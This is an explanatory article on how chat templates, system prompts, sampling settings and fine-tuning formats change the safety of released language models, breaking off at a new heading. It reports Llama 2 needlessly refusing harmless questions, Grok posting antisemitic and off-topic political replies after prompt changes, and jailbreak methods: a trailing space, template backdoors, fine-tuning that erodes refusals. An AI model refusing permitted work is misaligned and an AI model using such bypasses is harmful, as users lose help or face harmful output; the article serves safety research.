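# How chat templates, system prompts and other packaging change the safety of released AI models

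## What is released with a model's weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are usually called open-weight models. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

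To work as a chatbot, a model needs more than its weights. Other components turn the conversation into tokens, arranged as they were in training, then pick reply tokens from the model's probabilities and stop the reply in the right place. Developers release some of these components with the weights, and the companies and hobbyists who run the model add their own software. These components matter for safety because developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests using one particular arrangement of tokens. Changing that arrangement, by accident or on purpose, can make the same weights behave differently.

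### From a list of messages to a reply

*Key Concepts*, the guide that Alibaba's Qwen team wrote for its Qwen3 models, contains a short example conversation. The system message, which holds the operator's instructions, is "You are a cat." The user message is "hello". An application stores these as a list of two entries, each with a role and content.

The model cannot read a list. A chat template, which is a small program usually written in the Jinja language, turns the list into a single piece of text. Qwen's template uses ChatML, a format that OpenAI created. If OPEN and CLOSE stand in for ChatML's two reserved markers and ↵ for a line break, the rendered text is:

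`OPEN system ↵ You are a cat. CLOSE ↵ OPEN user ↵ hello CLOSE ↵ OPEN assistant ↵`

The last few pieces, from the third OPEN onward, are the generation prompt, which comes from neither message and puts the model at the start of an assistant's reply. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open-weight models, warns in its *Chat templates* documentation that a model without this prompt may carry on writing the user's message. This can happen because a chat model still works by continuing a sequence.

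The tokenizer then splits ordinary text into common chunks and converts each chunk into a number. In Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), for example, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917 for SmolLM3, a small model. Each of the two markers is a control token with a single reserved number. Qwen's control tokens come directly after its 151,643 ordinary tokens, and its *added_tokens.json* lists the opening marker as 151644 and the closing marker as 151645. The role names are tokenized as ordinary words. The operator's instruction and the user's greeting are now in one sequence of integers, and only a few markers and role names distinguish them.

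An inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text, passes that row of tokens through the model and gets back a probability for each possible next token. It draws one according to the sampling settings, adds it to the row and repeats. The reply ends when the model produces the end-of-turn marker, provided the engine treats that marker as a signal to stop. Most engines have a setting for the end of a whole sequence but not for the end of a turn, so Qwen puts its end-of-turn marker in the end-of-sequence setting.

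### The parts, and who can change them

Other parties may handle a model between its developer and its user. A repackager converts or compresses the model and uploads the result, a host runs the model on its servers and sells access, and a deployer builds a product on it. One organization can fill several of these roles.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each next token | Developer; repackager, host or deployer, by compression or further training |
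| Tokenizer and its configuration | Split text into numbered tokens; list the control tokens | Developer; repackager during conversion; host, through its choice of engine |
| Chat template | Arranges messages, roles and markers into one text | Developer; repackager; host or deployer; sometimes the user, request by request |
| Default system prompt | Supplies instructions when nobody else does | Developer or repackager; a deployer can override it, as can a user with direct access |
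| Default sampling settings | Govern how the engine draws each token | Developer or repackager; host; deployer or user, where the host allows it |
| Optional code | Does work that the standard software cannot | Developer or repackager; host or deployer decides whether to run it |
| File format | Holds the parts together | Developer or repackager |

A typical Hugging Face repository keeps these parts in separate files, and the location of the chat template varies. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* says that Amazon's Bedrock service accepts a template in a Jinja file, a JSON file, or a field in the tokenizer's configuration.

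The GGUF format instead packs everything into one file. Its specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, has a field for the chat template next to the weights and vocabulary. It also cautions that tokenizers built on the embedded vocabulary may be less accurate than the original. Sampling settings can now go into the file as well, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 post from the makers of a library for running models locally. The same post points out that Hugging Face's software, llama.cpp (a popular engine for GGUF files) and NobodyWho's own library each run templates with a different implementation of Jinja. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, so that leaves some room for them to disagree. (A few older file formats carry a different danger: loading the file can run code hidden in it.)

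Developers typically publish full-precision weights, which are too large for most personal computers, so volunteers repackage them as the compressed GGUF files that people actually run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, across roughly 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates. Many of the templates differ for legitimate reasons, since model families use different formats. But a third party has handled every template in a repackaged file and could have added hidden instructions.

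Hosts can change the sampling settings and chat template that a model is released with. According to *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the manual for the widely used inference engine vLLM, the server applies the developer's recommended sampling settings by default. At launch, an operator can turn this off or supply a different template. Individual requests can also include a template. As an example of recommended settings, Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B.

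Deployers are most likely to forget the optional code. The instructions for Qwen-7B-Chat, an early Qwen model, told users to load the tokenizer with an option that lets Python code from the repository run on their machine. A revision to that repository, *refactor tokenization and update readme*, added a comment that "injection attack prevention" was now off by default. The comment probably refers to a guard that stops the tokenizer from treating the text of a control token as a real one when a user types it. If so, a routine code update changed a security default without changing the weights.

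Some protections are not released with the weights. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems.

### One formula

All of this fits in a line:

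$$y \sim p_\theta\big(y \mid T(s, m)\big) \quad \text{under sampling settings } d$$

Here $y$ is the reply, $\theta$ the weights, $s$ the system prompt, $m$ the rest of the conversation and $T$ the chat template, including the tokenizer. The engine draws $y$ one token at a time, and each draw depends on $T(s, m)$ and on the reply so far. Fogel and colleagues use similar notation and usefully treat a released model as the pair $(\theta, T)$. Checking that $\theta$ matches the developer's copy verifies only one of the terms that shape the reply, and the same weights can behave differently with a different $T$, $s$ or $d$.

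The effects can be large. gpt-oss takes its reasoning level from a short phrase in the system prompt. OpenAI reports that, without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low level and 92.5% at the high level on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Both runs used the same weights and differed only in the phrase in $s$ and the amount of reasoning it set off.

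Changes to $T$ can matter just as much. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes a switch in Qwen3's template that inserts an empty block where the model's reasoning would go, so that the model skips the reasoning. Templates can also fill in $s$ without anyone noticing. When a deployer supplied no system message, Qwen2.5 used a default that introduced the model as Qwen and as a helpful assistant. The earlier edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives this default in full. Qwen3 has no default, so it runs without a system message if the deployer leaves the field blank.

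A hypothetical example shows how $d$ can affect safety. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model assigns a 90% probability to the first token of a refusal and 10% to the first token of a compliant answer. At temperature 1, with no other limits, one reply in ten starts to comply. Temperature 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results, which cuts the compliant share to about one in forty. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, which removes the compliant opening in this case. The model would therefore look safe with Llama 3.3's recommended settings but not with looser ones.

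### Counting refusals

To find out whether a change in packaging has made a model less safe, researchers usually send it a fixed list of harmful requests and count the bad answers. The attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests answered harmfully, according to the grader}}{\text{requests sent}}$$

and the phrase "according to the grader" carries a lot of weight.

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used one of the simplest graders. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no such phrase. The first authors then read 80 replies, ten per model, and found that the rule had classified 74 correctly. That is decent for a word search, but with a sample of 80, the true error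 rate could be from about 3% to 15%.

The grader also miscounts gibberish as harmful, because gibberish contains no apology. Lin and colleagues added stray characters to the end of the prompt and read the replies. They found that punctuation marks were more likely than a space to produce nonsense that was not truly harmful. This is a problem for research on packaging in general, because a broken format tends to make the model's replies less coherent. The grader's error rate can then rise in the condition being tested, and part of an apparent loss of safety may be a loss of coherence.

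Other researchers have a second language model or human readers grade the replies, and these graders often disagree with a word search. The word search looks for refusal phrases, while a judge with a written rubric usually assesses whether the reply would help someone do harm. If a reply apologizes and then supplies the instructions, the word search counts it as a refusal, but the judge marks it as harmful. The word search also counts a polite change of subject as compliance if it contains no refusal phrase, though the judge would mark it as harmless. Two careful judges can still disagree about a reply that is vague, fictional or wrong. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons under a single grader are more reliable, as long as somebody has read a sample of the replies.

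Sample size matters as well. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 58% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

### Why safety training may not carry over

Safety training uses many harmful requests paired with refusals, normally formatted with the developer's template. This raises the probability of a refusal given $T(s, m)$ when $T$ is that template. The effect may not carry over to another template, and only testing can show whether it does.

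Lin and colleagues compare the problem to image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a trivial change if they have only seen one kind of input. They added one space to the end of the rendered prompt, and the share of replies graded harmful rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. MPT-7B's rise from 15% to 21% could easily be chance.

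In English text, the tokenizer nearly always joins a space to the word after it, so a space is rarely its own token. When Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, a number was what most often followed a lone space. They suspected that the stray space nudges a model toward starting a numbered list, and a reply that begins as a list is already past the point where a refusal would go. The first tokens of the replies fit this explanation. Many models opened with a number when the space was added, while none did under the normal template.

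But Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 rose only from 0% to 3%. Their most likely next tokens also hardly changed. So training can produce refusals that survive this kind of disruption, and the other models' fragility comes from how they were made rather than from templates themselves. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact numbers should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

Newer models may depend on their format in other ways. OpenAI trained gpt-oss in a custom format named harmony, which ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages when instructions conflict. The model can apply that ranking only if the rendered text marks who wrote each message. If an engine puts the developer's rules in the user's message, the model still receives every word of them, but without the marker showing that they came from the developer.

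A deployer who wants to match the training format first has to find out what it was, and for a long time that was hard. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that announced its chat template feature, said that formats were sometimes in a model's documentation and sometimes not written down anywhere. It called a wrong format "a silent error" because the software reports no error and the model performs worse. Important models had already been trained on incompatible formats, so a single standard could not solve the problem. Hugging Face instead stored each model's format as a template with its tokenizer.

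Developers were inconsistent about releasing template information. Of the eight open models that Lin and colleagues examined in 2024, four came with a paper describing the template used in fine-tuning (Vicuna, Falcon, Llama 3 and ChatGLM). Five included a template configuration in their Hugging Face upload (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, ChatGLM and Guanaco). Only Llama 3 and ChatGLM had both, and MPT had neither.

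Support for templates has since improved. Hugging Face's current documentation treats a bundled template as normal for a chat model and recommends training the model with that template. In 2023, a model without a template silently received a generic one for its family. Hugging Face's library dropped that fallback in version 4.44, and vLLM now returns an error for any chat request to a model that has no template, which is much better than a silent fallback. Some chat models still come without a template, so the operator has to find or write one. Hugging Face's documentation also discusses the wrong format only as a performance problem, so a deployer who read only that page would have no particular reason to check whether a model with a bad template still refuses harmful requests.

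## Llama 2 and its recommended safety prompt

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2, released in July 2023, to refuse harmful requests, and also wrote a system prompt for them. The prompt contained instructions to "answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe" and to avoid content such as racist, toxic or illegal material. This kind of system prompt is called a safety prompt. Meta's official code added Llama 2's to conversations by default.

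Meta's main safety test used about 2,000 adversarial requests, with three people rating each reply. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, point out that Meta ran all its published evaluations of the chat models with the safety prompt. The scores therefore applied to the weights and the prompt together, and anyone who used a different system prompt was running a combination Meta had not scored.

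Meta trained part of the safety prompt's effect into the model's weights, using a technique called context distillation. Meta put short safety instructions in front of adversarial requests, collected the safer replies, and then trained the model to give those replies without the instructions. It used the technique selectively, because applying it to ordinary requests made the model vaguer and more likely to refuse requests it should have answered.

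### Needless refusals

Users soon complained that the chat models refused too much. In the Hugging Face discussion *Chat prompt format?*, mike-ravkine wrote that the model would "take any excuse it can find" to refuse, and that deleting the safety wording from the prompt helped "quite a bit". This was an informal test, and the prompt format may also have been wrong. mike-ravkine had reverse-engineered it, another participant thought the system message belonged in a different place, and the template on the repackager's page was wrong too.

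Meta had measured needless refusals before the release and reported a rate of about 0.05% on ordinary requests. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, called that figure "clearly very false". But the rate depends greatly on which requests are tested. Meta also tried 210 harmless requests chosen because they looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack. On those, the rate was between 15% and 27%, and it rose with the amount of safety data in training.

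For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. They put them to the 70-billion-parameter chat model with and without Meta's prompt and graded the replies by hand. With the prompt, the model refused 38% of the questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%.

The model did worst on questions with a harmless setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. With the prompt, it refused 24 of these 25 questions outright and partly refused the other one. Without the prompt, it still refused 15 of them and also declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers, so the weights caused a good share of the problem. Every question in the set is designed to provoke a mistaken refusal, so 38% is far above what an ordinary user would have seen.

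Meta then dropped the system prompt as the default setting. In a notice in *Llama 2*, the front page of its official code repository, Meta recommends this change to reduce false refusals. The code kept the prompt as an optional example. The notice mentions "evaluation and analysis" but gives no numbers. Röttger and colleagues say that Meta acted in response to an earlier draft of their paper and to other criticism. Lyu and colleagues describe the change as trading safety for helpfulness.

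The update changed the packaging but not the weights, so Meta's published safety scores no longer described the default setup. For plainly worded harmful requests, the loss of safety was probably small. Lyu and colleagues sent 400 such requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and counted no harmful answers with the prompt and 11 (2.75%) without it. Removing the same prompt from Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model from Mistral AI, raised the rate from 4.5% to 50%. Llama 2's refusals came mostly from its weights, while Mistral's model relied much more on the prompt. Scores for the weights and prompt together could not have shown this difference.

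Meta's later documentation for Llama 4, reproduced in *Suggested System Prompt*, goes further by offering a system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

### Training on school mathematics

Many deployers fine-tune a chat model before using it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Researchers already knew that this can weaken refusals even if the examples are harmless. Lyu and colleagues asked whether the format of the examples matters, and in particular whether a deployer should include the safety prompt in them.

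Their main experiment used Llama 2-7B-Chat and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems written in words. They fine-tuned the model in five formats:

- two plain-text formats that lacked Llama 2's instruction markers, one of them minimal and the other taken from an instruction-training project called Alpaca
- the same two formats with the instruction markers added
- the minimal chat format with Meta's safety prompt in front

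They trained three copies in each format, with different random seeds, and tested every copy in all five formats. This gave 25 combinations of training and test format.

The safety test used DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests written for the study, with 100 each on malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. This threshold is fairly strict, since even a reply rated 4 would count as safe.

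The results for the plain chat format and the safety prompt are below. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over the three seeds.

| Format in training | Format in testing | Mathematics score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.51% | 18.08% |
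| Safety prompt | Plain chat | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Plain chat | Safety prompt | 30.00% | 1.08% |

In the fourth row, which includes the developer's safety prompt in both training and testing, the model went from no harmful answers to about 72 in 400 (18%). Leaving the prompt out entirely gave 11%. A careful deployer would probably have chosen the fourth setup, because machine learning practitioners normally keep the training and test formats the same, and including the safety prompt in both seems cautious.

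In the last row, the deployer leaves the prompt out of training and adds it afterwards, which Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". This reduced the rate to about 4 harmful answers in 400 and lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. The gap between 18.08% and 1.08% is much larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 2.49 and 0.12 points, respectively).

The choice of harmful requests strongly affected what the experiment could detect. On AdvBench, the public collection that Lin and colleagues used for their trailing-space test, the model trained and tested with the safety prompt had an attack success rate of 0.32%, so a deployer who relied on AdvBench would have seen almost nothing wrong. Lyu and colleagues chose the four DirectHarm4 categories because fine-tuned models tended to fail on them, so 18.08% is not an estimate for harmful requests in general.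 *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) makes the broader point that harmless fine-tuning can seem to improve or damage safety depending on the benchmark and the grader. The comparisons between formats are more reliable because they were all made under one grader.

### How far the recipe carries over

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Mistral 7B Instruct. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and doctors. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, always with the safety prompt present at test time:

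| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Prompt included in training | Prompt left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |

Leaving the prompt out of training helped every time, but only the two Llama 2 rows ended close to their original rates. Mistral's 19% is more than four times its original rate, and I doubt many deployers would accept it. The damage also depends on the data, since training on ChatDoctor's conversations with doctors did far less harm than training on mathematics. A single run on OpenOrca, a large collection of general questions with worked answers, was closer to the mathematics result, at 21.5% when training included the prompt and 2.5% when it did not.

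The recipe is also weaker against deliberate attacks. Lyu and colleagues used a known attack that automatically searches for text to add to a harmful request. With the safety prompt, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on the original Llama 2 and 15% of the time on the version fine-tuned in the plain chat format. That is still lower than the 36.67% they measured for the same fine-tuned version without the prompt.

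A deployer could instead mix some refusals into the training data. Lyu and colleagues tried this with 2,483 harmful requests and safe replies, and it nearly eliminated harmful answers on AdvBench and DirectHarm4, whose requests are similar in style to the added ones. They then wrote 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. Even with the refusals mixed in, training and testing with the safety prompt gave a 12% attack success rate on these requests. Leaving the prompt out of training gave 4% with the refusals and 5% without them. The difference between 4% and 5% is too small to be meaningful in single runs on 100 requests, but the refusals did not reliably protect against requests unlike those in the added data.

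### Why leaving the prompt out helps

The proposed reason is that harmless examples can still teach a model to comply, and that it is most likely to comply when a new input resembles its training data. Every GSM8K example is a question followed by a direct answer, never a refusal. Putting the safety prompt before each one trains the model on thousands of examples in which compliance follows the prompt. Training without the prompt weakens the link between the prompt and refusal much less.

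Before fine-tuning, adding the safety prompt lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 2.75% to zero. After fine-tuning with the prompt, adding it at test time raised the rate from 6.83% to 18.08%. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning had turned the prompt into a cue for answering.

Other safety wrappers showed the same pattern. Self-Reminder, for example, puts a safety reminder before and after the user's message. The attack success rate was 21.5% when Lyu and colleagues trained and tested with it, but 0.17% when they trained in the plain chat format and added the reminder only for testing.

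An exact match between the training and test inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with Meta's prompt was still noticeably less safe when the researchers swapped in a different safety prompt. Changing the format also doesn't protect a model by itself, since the version trained in the plain chat format reached 20.5% when tested in the Alpaca chat format, which has no safety wording. The best results came from a new format that also contained a safety instruction. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model can combine a skill learned in one format with an instruction given in another, but they say their understanding of this is "quite limited".

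*DataShield* (2026) compared the internal activations of models before and after harmless fine-tuning, using the DirectHarm4 requests. The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had a stronger tendency to comply. This is some evidence for a learned habit of answering, although the comparison was not designed to test the effect of prompt formats.

### Distillation in 2026

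Models newer than Llama 2 have the same underlying weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 3 chat model on just 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate to 75.4%, and reports the same trend for Qwen2.5.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, extended the question about formats to distillation, a common way of making small models more capable. A small "student" model trains on example answers and also learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each token. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

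$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the student's error on the example answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The researchers set it to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight.

The experiments used three teacher and student pairs, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and a training set called Dolly, which contains harmless instructions and answers. One version of each student was trained with its family's chat template, and another on plain text with no control tokens. Both versions were then tested with the chat template, as they would be used in deployment. The safety tests were SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that researchers have also used to compare system prompts, and HarmBench, another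 collection of harmful requests.

| Student | Safety test | Before distillation | Trained without chat template | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |
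| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

In all six rows, the student trained with the chat template was less safe than the one trained without it. The size of the effect varies a lot, and Gemma's jump on SORRY-Bench is an outlier. Llama also became considerably less safe on HarmBench without the chat template. All the students are small, the training data came from one dataset, and automatic graders scored every reply. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the teachers without distillation. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma went from 12.05% to 46.36% on SORRY-Bench with the chat template and to 12.58% without it.

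This need not conflict with the Llama 2 experiment, where chat formats were generally safer than plain text when training and testing used the same format. Budathoki and colleagues always tested in the chat template, so their plain-text students met a different format at test time. The Llama 2 experiment also included such a mismatch. Training in minimal plain text and testing in the plain chat format gave 7.83%, compared with 11% for using the chat format in both.

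The plain-text students may have stayed safer because they learned less. Gemma's score for useful answers, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.35 to 30.18 with the chat template but only to 23.63 without it. Budathoki and colleagues reply that lower usefulness did not always go with lower attack success rates. For example, a Llama student distilled in plain text was less useful than one fine-tuned in the chat template but gave more harmful answers on HarmBench. That comparison changes the training method as well as the format, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. When they mixed the two formats half and half, Gemma got nearly all of the usefulness gain (29.60), but its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.94%. This trade-off between safety and usefulness is much worse than Llama 2's loss of 3.5 points in mathematics.

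The results are also uneven when the teacher and student use different templates. Whether the two templates match seems to matter more than the student's template alone, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.36% when both teacher and student used the chat template, 19.18% when neither did, 18.33% when only the student did, and 16.90% when only the teacher did. Llama's HarmBench rate was 39.75% when both used the chat template, 29.81% when both used plain text, and 13.44% and 11.44% in the two mismatched runs. Mismatched students may simply learn less from their teachers, but the researchers give no usefulness scores for these runs to check this.

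They also measured whether distillation changed each student's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean no change. For Gemma, the similarity was 0.99 after plain-text training and 0.53 after training with the chat template. Training with the template also roughly halved the separation between harmful and harmless requests along this direction. This is a little at odds with *DataShield*, which found the two kinds of request still clearly separable, though they can remain so even when the separation is weaker.

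All of those measurements used the chat template, not the format the plain-text students trained on. When Budathoki and colleagues also ran the safety tests in plain text, these students looked much less safe. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 40.99%, against 19.92% for the original model in the same format. Qwen's was 57.65%, against 54.09% for the student trained with the chat template. Plain-text training had weakened these models' refusals, but testing in the chat template had mostly hidden it. A deployer who fine-tunes this way and later changes the template, or lets users send raw text to the model, could expose a loss of safety that the original tests missed.

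## Grok in 2025: failures traced to instructions around the model

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in public with real users, whereas the Llama 2 results came from controlled tests. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and replies to posts that tag @grok. In May 2025 it kept raising one political subject in unrelated conversations, and in July it posted antisemitic messages. Both times, xAI blamed the text around the model rather than the model itself.

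### May: one subject in unrelated replies

On May 14, Grok began replying to ordinary questions with comments about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid chant, according to *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the same thing happened to someone trying to confirm a baseball player's salary. Anyone on X can read Grok's replies, so users and journalists noticed the pattern quickly and shared screenshots.

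xAI posted an explanation late the next day. The statement, which VentureBeat quotes at length, gives the cause as an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". An xAI employee had made it, as Newsday (2025) reported, and had got around the company's review process for prompt changes.

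The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer, and many were deleted. The Decoder reported that xAI restored the previous prompt. The company said when the problem began but not when it ended, so its exact duration is unclear.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. It did not name the employee, give the wording of the change or explain how the change had slipped past review. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" had done it. That reply is no evidence at all, since the model was generating a plausible answer and had not witnessed anything.

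In February, users had also spotted a prompt change that affected how Grok handled claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune.

### July: old instructions come back

xAI's account of the July failure is much more detailed. The company posted it through the Grok account late on July 11, and *Groks instructies*, a page on a personal website, reproduces it in full.

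At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code "upstream" of the Grok bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives any text. The update unexpectedly revived instructions that xAI had retired and added them to the model's input. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and switched off the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update. By then Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

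The revived text contained eleven instructions, and most of them look harmless. One told Grok to reply in the language of the post, and another told it to admit when it was guessing. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means taking parts out and checking whether the behavior changes. The company blamed three instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
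- it should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply
- it should "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and to reinforce the views already in a thread. If the earlier posts were hateful, matching their tone meant writing another hateful post. Grok could then read that reply as part of the thread the next time someone tagged it.

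Musk had already said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which fits this explanation. But Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, which fits less well unless the material came from other posts in the thread.

In May the employee edited the system prompt ($s$ in the earlier notation) directly, and in July the code update added text to it. xAI says the July update was "independent of the underlying language model" and affected no other service using a Grok model. If so, $\theta$ stayed the same throughout.

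xAI's testing also did not catch the failure. The company says that it tests each new version of the model alone and then again with the X account's prompt and tools. But the July 7 update did not introduce a new model, and xAI does not say whether the code went through the same tests. The checks xAI promised in May were aimed at employees who edited the prompt without review, but an engineer could follow that rule and still bring back old instructions by changing code elsewhere. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what checks xAI had put in place since May and whether its tests had shown any warning signs.

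xAI deleted the old instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that the problem had gone. It also said that it had added monitoring and new steps before each release.

A smaller problem with the newly released Grok 4 followed within days. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and sometimes gave that as its answer. When someone asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its remedy, which was to adjust the prompts. The search tool gave the model bad text, but the model's own reasoning led it to search for Musk's opinions, so packaging only partly explains this case.

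### How far to believe xAI's explanation

The circumstantial evidence that an instruction in the prompt caused Grok's behavior in May is fairly good. The behavior started suddenly, concerned one subject whatever the user had asked, and stopped within hours. An instruction present in every conversation would produce that pattern. A company can also edit a prompt far faster than it can retrain a model, as Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) when discussing Grok's July changes.

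The July failure is harder to trace because xAI changed several things within a few days. Musk had just promoted an update that was supposed to improve Grok's answers "significantly". xAI had also told Grok, in its public system prompt, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) dates that edit to the July 4 weekend, while Hansen dates a change to the prompt to Monday, July 7. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the directive on July 8. xAI switched off Grok's replies the same day. The company later blamed a different sentence on the same theme and did not mention this one.

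The company's first response also doesn't fit well with its later one. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a July 8 post in which xAI said that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and that it could "update the model". A filter on replies, a change to the model and the removal of two sets of instructions could each have improved Grok's behavior, so the improvement that followed doesn't show which of them mattered.

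xAI's ablations were the right kind of experiment, since they could keep the weights fixed while changing the instructions. But the company published no counts: not how many replies it tested, nor how many were antisemitic with and without each line. Nobody outside could repeat the work, because the weights were private. A developer could have sent the revived instructions to Grok through xAI's paid interface, but without knowing whether it was the same version of the model or what other text xAI was adding. Even the wording is slightly uncertain. xAI's statement gives the "tell it like it is" line in two forms, and it puts quotation marks around an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that does not appear in the list in those words.

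A company also has an obvious reason to prefer to blame stale code rather than bad training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was unsurprising from a model first trained on unfiltered online text. Czopek concludes that both the training and the instructions probably played a role.

These explanations are compatible, because a prompt's effect depends on the model's weights. When Lyu and colleagues removed Meta's safety prompt from Llama 2 and from Mistral's model, for example, the effect differed between the two. Another model given Grok's eleven instructions might only have produced rude replies. So even if xAI is right that the weights did not change, they may still have contributed to the failure.

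### What the published prompts let an outsider check

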